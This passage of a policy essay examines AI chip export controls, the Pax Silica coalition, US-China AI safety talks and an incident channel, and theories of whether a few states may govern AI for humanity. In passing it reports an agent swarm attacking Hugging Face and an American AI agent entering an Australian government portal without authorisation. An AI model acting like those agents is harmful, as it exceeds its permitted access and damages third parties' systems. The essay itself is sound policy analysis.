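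The rule may also fail in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency's earlier support for a bill that would have let it regulate such rentals suggests that it doubted it already could. BIS also said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale took this unusual remark as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

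### Whether membership protected anyone

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any recipient in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal in these five countries. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day BIS released the rule.

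The United Arab Emirates also signed the declaration and kept better terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but officials apply a presumption of approval, and some approved recipients need no licence. Since the two members have the same status but got very different treatment, each country's own bargain with Washington seems to matter more than membership.

The control on serving Chinese customers applied to both countries. The law firm Katten warned its clients in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the control applies to data centres in allied countries too. BIS also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions.

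Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check companies in the country but added that "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. Two days earlier, his government had signed a text that reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce members' "respective policies". The two positions are only just compatible, and only because the text requires so little.

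Wong is worried about access to chips for Singapore's own companies and data centres. Customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 1%. Most of the chips that concern Washington may never have entered the country, in which case its customs officers could not have stopped them. Singapore is a founding member of a group that promised to share technology, but it is now negotiating for access separately. Its ministries have asked the United States about "trusted access" for local companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*.

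In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", which cut off Japanese and British users, whose countries are coalition members, along with Chinese ones. Thirteen days after the order, Helberg welcomed ministers to the Pax Silica summit in Washington. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance, and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding". The coalition's founding declaration had promised only that members would "endeavor" to give trusted partners access.

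The order was short-lived and probably did users little lasting harm. But it showed that controlling access to models gives faster leverage than controlling the supply of chips, because chips a customer has already installed keep working for years.

Some partners have started looking for alternatives. On 2 December, eight European companies agreed in Paris to cooperate on AI, and two of them, ASML and Mistral, plan to build European computing capacity for frontier models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said there that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year (HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*). European data centres will still need American chips for some years, but each time Washington uses its leverage on partners, it gives them more reason to fund alternatives.

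### How long the leverage will last

A threat to withhold chips works only on developers who need them, and developers need fewer chips each year to get the same result because training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of 100 in about 4.2 years, or in about 2.6 years if the yearly factor is six.

Suppose that a model able to break into well-defended networks takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. A Chinese company with 750 rented H100s, about as many as a data centre could provide before the new rule applied, would need more than four years at full speed. If the compute required fell a hundredfold, the same company would need about 15 days.

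In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, and controls on chips would lose their effect much sooner at 5 months than at 14.

| Time for the computing needed to halve | Fall in a year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
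|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 2.8 years |

These estimates measure only how well models predict text and leave out the later training that teaches models to reason or act as agents, which may have improved faster. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain came from methods that help large training runs more than small ones. If they are right, developers with few chips have gained less than the average suggests, and the club's leverage over them will last longer.

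Better methods also benefit the states with the most chips, so those states can keep their lead in the newest capabilities. That lead helps them in a race but does less for safety, because a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after a better model appears.

Many outsiders will not need to train their own models, because the developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and run. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had put the gap at about a year. Both figures come from test scores, which may overstate what open models can do if their developers train them to do well on popular tests. The gap also depends on the decisions of a few companies, and would start to grow if the leading Chinese developers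 stopped publishing their weights.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. That is too few for the MIRI draft to require registration, let alone for BIS to notice. One server can run many agents at once, so even a swarm of nearly 700 agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, would probably need no more than a modest data centre. An embargo that began today could not take back models people have already downloaded.

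Smuggling weakens the controls further. Chen, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, cites reports that a network of companies linked to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, re-exported at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At about $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, that would be about 240,000 chips, more than twice the MIRI researchers' lower estimate for all smuggling. The reports are allegations, and if the chips were newer models, there were probably fewer of them, each more powerful. It seems clearer that enforcement was slow. Chen notes that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and that the company advertised remote access on its website.

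Chinese chips are the weakest of these threats for now, because Huawei makes so few. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He has an interest in presenting the controls as a success. But if Chinese buyers are already turning down chips they are allowed to buy, a threat to stop selling those chips will have little effect on them.

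Control of chips probably gives enough leverage to slow Chinese frontier training for several years. It is much less effective against a capability that somebody has already released, and it may delay others from repeating an old training run by as little as under three years or as much as almost eight.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The September agreement followed about eight hours of talks in New York between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, besides the incident channel, both governments announced faster work on military crisis communications. The announced measures do not limit which AI models either country may train. The next round of talks on AI was due by November.

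The channel was not working by mid-November. According to VOA (2026), which cited Reuters, the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said they would use that month's talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and to share ways of testing advanced systems.

The United States and China still have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If the attack on Hugging Face had hit a Chinese company instead, Triolo's trigger would clearly have required a warning, but the Americans could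 have argued that the harm was not serious enough to meet Chan's standard.

Washington and Beijing can't use a hotline to report incidents they don't know about. Triolo thinks each would first need to make its leading AI companies report serious incidents to their own government, and would need technical staff to run the hotline. In the Australian case, months passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. A hotline would have been no faster if OpenAI had not told Washington about the breach.

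Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. He first spoke of "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include a drone choosing its target. But later in the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under that wording, a drone could choose its own targets once a general had ordered the operation.

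The Chinese account was less specific. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, summarised it as a promise of greater cooperation on AI and drug controls and a plan for a stable relationship. The United States had not yet published its own account, so describing the Shenzhen result as a set of "minimum guardrails" for AI relies on Bessent's interview. Even by his account, the guardrail applies to armed forces and would not limit what companies could train.

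At the UN, Trump rejected "globalist" control in the same week as the September summit. He seems to object less to talking about AI risk than to letting other countries vote on it. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), so he may not want rules from a two-country deal either.

The two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Import duties and the tariff truce are likely to take up much of their meeting. The G20 also includes India, Brazil and the EU, but the United States, as host, can do a great deal to keep AI rules off the agenda.

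### The charge of a duopoly

A commentator in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, complained that the two powers had built "a private room for themselves" while 20 other countries were asking for a wider institution. The commentator feared that a dialogue about stability could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. The two governments might, for example, agree on what counts as an incident or a dangerous capability, then present that definition to other countries as settled.

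Supporters of the dialogue reply that rivals have to talk before anyone can verify anything. Inspectors need an agreed list of what to inspect, and the two sides do not yet share a definition of an AI accident. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that talks can still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit strategic missiles.

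The charge of duopoly is premature, because the United States and China have agreed on nothing that binds a third country. They are also competing for customers, which gives countries such as India some bargaining power, as the Tribune's commentator acknowledged. But the complaint about exclusion is already fair. When an American agent entered an Australian government portal, Australia was the country that most needed a warning, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have given it one.

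The two governments could answer much of the complaint by publishing their definition of an incident, inviting comments on it, and promising to warn any country whose systems are affected. These steps would not require a UN vote or slow their own talks, and would show whether they meant the channel to serve anyone else.

### Which states have leverage over which others

| Who acts | Whom they can constrain | What they can use | What weakens it |
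|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own developers; foreign users of its models; foreign buyers and renters of its chips | National law, chips, access to models | Smuggling, open-weight models, retaliation |
| Pax Silica members together | Chinese frontier developers | Chips, memory, lithography machines | No common list of controls |
| Netherlands and South Korea | American and Chinese chip supply | Lithography machines and memory | Dependence on American parts and protection |
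| China | Its own developers; chipmakers abroad | National law, minerals | Damage to its own trade |
| United States and China together | Nearly all frontier developers | Their own laws | No agreement to limit training |

The United States cannot tighten its controls without limit, partly because China has leverage over it. China had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics. The suspension was due to end in late November, and the wider trade truce on 10 January. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new chip rule. According to the Atlantic Council article, Pax Silica's members still depend on countries outside the group for minerals, and Australia and India cannot supply enough on their own.

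The Netherlands and South Korea could in theory put pressure on the United States, which needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory as much as China does. But the effect would be slow, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they already have. Micron could replace some of the Korean memory. American lawmakers are considering the MATCH Act, which would push partners to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and impose unilateral restrictions on their companies if they refused. The United States is therefore more likely to restrict ASML's sales than the Dutch government is to limit what OpenAI trains.

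Pax Silica has the most leverage over Chinese developers and the least over American ones, who build most frontier models. The group has no procedure for restraining its strongest member, the United States, which has already restricted the others. Limiting an American training run would require a decision by the US government. In June, the Commerce Department showed that it can make a leading developer withdraw a model almost at once, and Congress could use the same kind of power against unsafe models wherever their users live.

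## What could entitle a few states to act for humanity

The US government can switch off a model that people in dozens of countries use, but that power doesn't give it the right to decide for them. Governments and the designers of clubs of states often claim that right by saying they act for humanity, which can mean three different things.

Suppose a man's kitchen catches fire while he is away, and his neighbour puts it out. She acts for his benefit, and the result shows whether she succeeded. If she then tells his insurer what he would want, she speaks in his name, and he may later say that she got it wrong. She acts with his authority only if he gave it to her, for instance by signing a power of attorney, so even if she handles the fire well, she has no right to sell the house without it.

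A club could likewise save everyone from a disaster without having authority from anybody outside its own members.

### How governments appeal to humanity

In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 states and the EU affirmed that AI should be safe and trustworthy "for the good of all". In October 2023, G7 leaders wrote that they wanted to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks "for the common good worldwide". Both groups claimed to benefit people elsewhere, but not that those people had asked for their help. They did not need to claim this because neither text bound anyone.

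Forethought's proposed AGI project would aim to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity". The project would have the power to stop other people's training runs and to limit the values that developers give the AI, although its aim sounds equally modest. The draft treaty also defines "beneficial" AGI as AGI that improves people's reasoning and cooperation, helps protect individual rights, and helps people live longer and happier lives. Few people would object to these goals. They would disagree about what the goals require, for example when a person's rights conflict with a community's customs, and the nine founders could settle such disagreements for everyone.

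China used stronger language in November 2026, after ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity, VOA reported. The ministry also called AI "a common asset of humanity", according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The owners of an asset normally have a say in what happens to it, but in the reported remarks the ministry named no body through which humanity could have that say. The seabed convention, by contrast, created an Authority to act on mankind's behalf. China was also speaking in humanity's name during a dispute with a rival, and it is itself one of the two leading AI powers.

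The newspaper added that a country with stronger technology has a greater responsibility to provide open and stable public goods. By that standard, China owes other countries some influence over Chinese laboratories too.

### Schmitt's warning

In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt adapted a line from the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon to say that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. Schmitt argued that a state that fights in the name of humanity takes a word that belongs to everyone and uses it against its enemy. The enemy then appears to stand outside humanity, and the war may become especially cruel.

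Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933 and defended its rule, so he is a poor guide to the humane treatment of enemies. His warning still applies to some AI proposals. Under the MIRI draft, members could attack a data centre in a state that had not signed the agreement. They would see that state as a threat to humanity, which would make compromise very hard.

Taken literally, however, Schmitt's line is too sweeping, because some dangers do threaten everyone, and people who point them out are not always cheating. It helps to ask who bears the burden of a club's actions. A club that slows its own laboratories for humanity's sake bears most of the burden itself, but it may gain if it slows only other countries' laboratories.

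### The argument from emergency

The strongest case for acting without permission starts from rescue. It has four premises.

1. The harm would fall on everyone.
2. Only a few states can prevent it.
3. Whoever alone can prevent such a harm may do so without the others' consent.
4. The club would do only what is needed to prevent it.

If all four are true, the club may act without asking anyone else.

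Experts disagree about how likely the harm is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people from leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if developers built AI that could outperform humans at every task. Most put the chance lower. Even a 2% chance of extinction would justify drastic measures, so the first premise can hold without a consensus on the odds. But who decides that an emergency exists matters more the less experts agree.

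The second premise is true only if these few states can act beyond their borders. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Ordinary morality supports the third premise up to a point. A passer-by may break a window to rescue a child from a burning house, but she may not then take charge of the family. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) criticize as "duty dumping" the assumption that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. If being the only one able to help doesn't create a duty, it probably doesn't create a right to rule either.

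On one account, a right to rule requires more than a moral justification for making rules. People under the rules must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that doesn't depend on whether they like a particular rule. Someone who agreed to a club's rules has such a reason. An emergency could justify a few states in acting, but it wouldn't give a state outside the group, such as Brazil, a reason to obey the rules they made afterward.

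### Four cases

**One state deflects an asteroid.** Suppose astronomers find an asteroid large enough to end civilisation, and only one state has a rocket that could push it aside. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, so deflection is plausible. All four premises hold, and it would be absurd to wait for a vote. The case is harder if a smaller asteroid is heading for a single country, because too weak a push might make it hit a different country instead. The state with the rocket would be choosing who bears the risk, and the second country would have a strong claim to be consulted.

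When a club limits its own laboratories, its members don't need the emergency argument, because states may already regulate companies on their territory. Outsiders might wait longer for a new medicine, but they usually had no right to get it early. The slower pace that Amodei wants for American laboratories is a limit of this kind. His export controls are a harder case. A seller can normally refuse a customer, but a refusal by the only seller has much the same effect as a command.

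**A club stops a training run in an outsider state.** The outsider state could stop the run itself, so the club can't claim to be the only one able to prevent the harm until it has shown that government its evidence and asked it to act. If the government refuses, the club still has to be right about the danger. Suppose outsiders start 100 large training runs a year, five of them dangerous, and the club's inspectors catch all five but also flag ten harmless ones. Two-thirds of the runs the club stops would then be harmless. If the danger is extinction, stopping all 15 for an inspection may be reasonable. If the club keeps the ten harmless runs stopped afterwards, or lets its own companies continue with similar runs, it is doing more than preventing the harm.

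Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is a rough precedent. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because the reactor would produce material for nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack and considered Iraq entitled to redress. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing delayed Iraq's weapons programme or led Iraq to pursue it in secret. Israel's sincere fear and its ability to destroy the reactor did not settle whether it was entitled to do so.

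**A club builds superintelligence "for all".** The last premise fails here because the club would be creating the danger that was supposed to justify its actions, and exposing everyone to the risk of its own mistakes. If it succeeded, it could then decide how to share out the wealth and which values the system should follow, and those decisions go beyond rescue.

Supporters could reply that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful group should build it first. Forethought argues that a project with a monopoly could slow down at the most dangerous moments, when even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. That is a good reason to stop rivals and then pause, but it supports building superintelligence only if the club can't stop rivals without it. Training gets cheaper every year, so the club may eventually need superintelligence to stop them. Even then, the emergency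 would justify building only a system that could prevent dangerous rivals, and the club would need some other authority to use it for anything else.

### States as trustees

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argues that every state already owes something to people outside its borders. He compares being a sovereign state in the past to owning a large estate separated from the neighbours by rivers or deserts, and being one now to owning a small flat in a crowded tower with two hundred families.

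*AJIL Symposium* (Benvenisti, 2013), a summary of the article, gives three grounds for this duty. People can't control their own lives if foreign governments shape their opportunities without hearing them. All individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must be able to justify treating foreigners differently. And the earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for the exclusive use of its part.

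The duties he derives are deliberately small. A state may put its own citizens first, but it must consider foreigners' interests, give those affected a voice in its decisions, and accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. The United States would therefore owe Australia a prompt warning about an American agent in an Australian government portal, because it would lose almost nothing by sending one.

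The word "trustee" has a bad history. At the Berlin Conference of 1885, European powers invoked the well-being of Africans while formalising the division of African land. The League of Nations later used trusteeship to justify a new form of colonial rule. A club of states that called itself humanity's trustee could likewise present its control of computing power as a service to everyone else.

*The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2015) argues that we should not trust our trustees. People need the idea of a trust because they can't be sure what a powerful agent will do, so the agent has to prove that it serves them. Benvenisti prefers the word "trust" to "stewardship" because its history reminds people of the abuse. He insists that his theory limits states and gives them no licence to intervene abroad.

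This reply answers the colonial objection, but it also means that a club can't use the theory to justify stopping a training run in another country. The theory is about how powerful states should use the power they already have. It doesn't specify who would make them comply, and Benvenisti acknowledges that trustees need effective monitoring.

The idea has gained some legal support. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, when discussing fairness between generations. *Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2026) argues that the opinion supports its thesis that states must consider others as well as their own citizens. But advisory opinions don't bind states, and this one was about greenhouse gases.

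### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a test of legitimacy that existing institutions could pass without being fully democratic, and they rejected three simpler tests. The consent of all states isn't enough, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies is better, but those governments answer to their own voters and may neglect foreigners. A worldwide democracy would need a worldwide public, with a free press and protection for minorities, and no such public exists.

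Buchanan and Keohane's test begins with a strong presumption that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. The institution must also not persistently violate basic human rights, must provide benefits that people couldn't get without it, and must broadly follow its own procedures and aims. Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions, and they must be able to challenge its goals as well as its decisions. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, so that buyers can reasonably assume the worst.

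A pact between the United States and China would do poorly on this test if most other democracies objected. But Buchanan and Keohane accept that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution might fail one or two criteria and still be legitimate if the alternative was bad enough, no better arrangement was feasible, and the institution was able and willing to correct its faults. A pact to halt dangerous training might qualify if the two governments were really working to bring others in.

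Their remarks about consent also weaken a common defence of clubs, that states agree to join them. A state's agreement counts for much only if the state could reasonably have refused, and they doubt that weak states could refuse to join the World Trade Organization. A chip club works best when staying out is ruinous. Harsher penalties for staying out will lead more states to sign, but they also make those signatures weaker evidence that the states authorised anything.

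The test's obvious weakness is that a club could publish its reasons, listen to critics and carry on as before. Buchanan and Keohane reply that independent groups can gather information and national legislatures can impose penalties. This would help in the United States, where Congress has real power over AI companies, but much less in Malawi. They acknowledge this problem at the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors.

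### A vote for everyone affected

In a paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that people vote together with their neighbours because neighbours used to be the people whose choices affected one another most. Now that people regularly affect others far away, the same reasoning supports giving votes to foreigners.

Who is affected by a vote can depend on its result. Brazilians will be affected if American voters choose to limit exports, but not if they choose to leave exports alone, so nobody could list who should vote until the vote was over. Goodin proposed in 2007 to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. That list would be absurdly long for most decisions, but it would be the right one for deciding whether to build superintelligence, because some possible outcomes would affect every person alive.

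The nine founding states in Forethought's proposal would do poorly by this measure, because they would hold two-thirds of the project's equity but have about 9% of the world's people.

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl noticed how far the principle might lead when a friend half-seriously suggested that Latin Americans should vote in American elections. He found the suggestion troubling but not absurd. David Miller, another contributor to Bowman's volume, wants theorists to give more weight to political equality and solidarity. The world's eight billion people may not feel enough solidarity for the losing side to accept the result of a vote, particularly on a question of survival.

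A supporter of Goodin could answer that British men who already had the vote made similar excuses in the nineteenth century, and that a vote on one question doesn't need a world state. Citizens' panels or an assembly with seats allocated by population might be enough. But nobody could organise even these in the 6 to 12 months that worried Amodei.

Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, criticises the principle and separates a right to take part in a decision from weaker claims, such as having one's interests considered, being represented by an advocate or pleading one's case. A more modest option for a club is to meet those weaker claims, which it could do within months, though it couldn't call the result democratic.

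### Representatives nobody elected

Some political theorists think people can legitimately speak for others who never chose them. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented people in Africa who hadn't asked him to. Saward considers such a claim legitimate to the extent that the people it concerns accept it under conditions that let them judge it fairly.

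The G7 could point to the 57 countries in the Hiroshima process's Friends Group as a sign of acceptance. Those countries accepted a set of voluntary principles, so the G7 has some claim to speak for them on those principles. Their support wouldn't cover a ban on training AI models, and most people live in countries outside the Friends Group.

Laura Montanaro, in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012), adds that it matters who accepts a claim to represent others. A charity's donors in London may be able to punish it by withholding money, while the villagers it claims to represent can do nothing. She wants the people affected to be the ones who can authorise the representative and hold it to account, even without an election. If an American president claimed to restrain AI for humanity, American voters and companies could punish him, but Malawians could not.

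The weakness of this approach is that the club could mistake fearful silence for agreement. A government whose hospitals run on the club's models may be afraid to complain. Saward's condition about fair judgement rules out counting such silence as agreement, but outsiders would still need a safe way to say no, such as a guarantee that the club won't cut off anyone who rejects its claim. The short-lived American ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models suggests that such a guarantee would be valuable but hard to believe.

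### Domination between peoples

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master may get everything he wants, but he is unfree because the master could change his mind. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit applies the idea to relations between countries. A people is dominated if another state, a company or an international agency can interfere in its affairs in ways the people does not control, even if none ever does.

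This describes the position of America's allies quite well. Japan, for example, learned from the June ban that Washington could cut it off without asking, and has had to plan for that since. Superintelligence built "for all" by nine governments would be the extreme case, because people elsewhere could live long and happy lives and still depend on those governments' goodwill.

A state outside the club can dominate people too. If a laboratory there built a system that could overpower every army, the club's members would be at that state's mercy. Someone who opposes domination might therefore want the club to stop the laboratory. Pettit's theory doesn't rule this out, because he objects only to power that the people under it can't control. A limit that applied equally to the club's own laboratories, and that outsiders could challenge before an independent body, would be much less objectionable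 than one the club could change at will.

Pettit's remedies are common institutions and alliances among weaker states. A bloc of AI-using countries that could close its markets to a developer would fit the second remedy. So would the MIRI researchers' idea of moving American and Chinese data centres to third countries. His theory is less helpful to people oppressed by their own government, because protecting that government from foreigners wouldn't make them free. A dictator's complaint about foreign domination should be heard mainly for the sake of the people he rules.

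### What consent has given the Security Council

The UN Security Council is also a small group that acts for others, but a treaty authorizes it to do so. In Article 24 of the UN Charter, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it "acts on their behalf". They did this to make prompt action possible, which is the usual reason for preferring a small group. In Article 25, they also agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

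The Council has already used this authority to make rules about dangerous technology. In April 2004 it unanimously ordered every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some governments complained that fifteen states were making law for everyone, but they could hardly claim that nobody had given those states any power, as they could with a self-appointed group.

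The consent behind Article 24 is weaker than it looks. The Charter had 51 original members, only four of them in Africa, most of which was still under colonial rule. About three-quarters of today's members joined later, on terms they couldn't renegotiate, and few could realistically stay out. Any amendment needs the approval of all five permanent members. More than 50 UN members have never had a seat on the Council. Stopping mass violations of human rights is now one of the Council's chief goals, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest that its legitimacy suffers if its voting system makes it unable to do so.

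The veto also makes the authority one-sided. The Council could order Brazil to stop a training run, but not the United States or China, where almost all frontier training takes place.

Consent of this quality still has some value because it came before any particular dispute, it covers a defined subject, and the Council must report to the General Assembly and respect the Charter's purposes. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, so the five permanent members can't pass one without at least four others. If the United States and China wanted to stop a dangerous AI training run in a third country, a Council resolution would give them a much better claim to act for the world than an agreement between themselves. Bringing the matter to the Council would take days or weeks, but they could usually wait that long. France, Britain or Russia might veto the resolution, which would leave the two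 governments with only the emergency argument.

### What a club would owe to outsiders

None of these accounts is about AI clubs, so most of the entries below are inferences from their principles.

| Account | Reasons | Complaint | Scope | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency argument | Evidence of the danger, and of why milder measures would fail | Review as soon as the danger allows | Prevention only | When the danger has passed |
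| Benvenisti | An explanation of how the club weighed foreigners' interests | A hearing before the decision | The members' own decisions; no licence to intervene | No fixed date |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Public justifications that independent groups can check | Challenges to the club's goals as well as its decisions | No violation of basic human rights | Consent that members renew |
| Goodin | Enough information for people to vote | A vote | What the voters allow | The next vote |
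| Saward and Montanaro | Enough information to judge the club's claim | A safe way to reject the claim | What the people affected have accepted | When they withdraw acceptance |
| Pettit | Reasons that every people could accept | A challenge before an independent body | No power that its authors can extend alone | Powers that lapse unless outsiders agree to renew them |

Goodin's requirement is the hardest to meet, because only a vote would satisfy it. A small group that accepts limits could meet the others, and governments have tried most of those limits elsewhere.

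Giving reasons is the easiest step. The group could publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment for 60 days and then answer the main objections. It would have to keep some evidence secret, such as instructions for misusing a model, but it could let scientists from states outside the group examine that evidence in confidence. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has met within ten working days of any Security Council veto to debate it. The debate can't reverse the veto, but it lets other states publicly question the state that cast it.

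A right to complain about the club requires someone outside it to hear the case. In 2001 the Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and states froze his assets. He couldn't see the evidence or appeal to anyone independent at the UN. The EU's highest court ruled in his favour in 2008, and the next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings. Since 2011, a name comes off that list 60 days after the ombudsperson recommends its removal, unless all the committee's members want to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi's name came off in 2012. A developer whose harmless training run the club had stopped could use a similar procedure, though it should take much less time than the eleven years Kadi spent on the list.

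The limits on the club's powers would have to be specific. A founding text could allow the club to inspect large data centres and stop training above a published threshold, but forbid it to use those powers to protect its own companies. The clearest safeguard would be to apply the same threshold within member states. A rule against building superintelligence without wider consent would matter even more, because every other limit depends on outsiders still being able to resist the club.

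An end date does little to limit the founders' power if they can extend it alone, as the nine founders in Forethought's proposal could by amending their treaty. If outsiders must agree, they might let the powers lapse while the danger is still real, so a short extension for further talks would be sensible. The Roman Republic allowed a dictator to take command in an emergency, normally for no more than six months. The limit held for centuries, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar had armies that nobody in Rome could stop. Other states could probably make a club that only inspected data centres give up its powers on time, because they could expel its inspectors, but they might not be able to do the same to a club that had built superintelligence.
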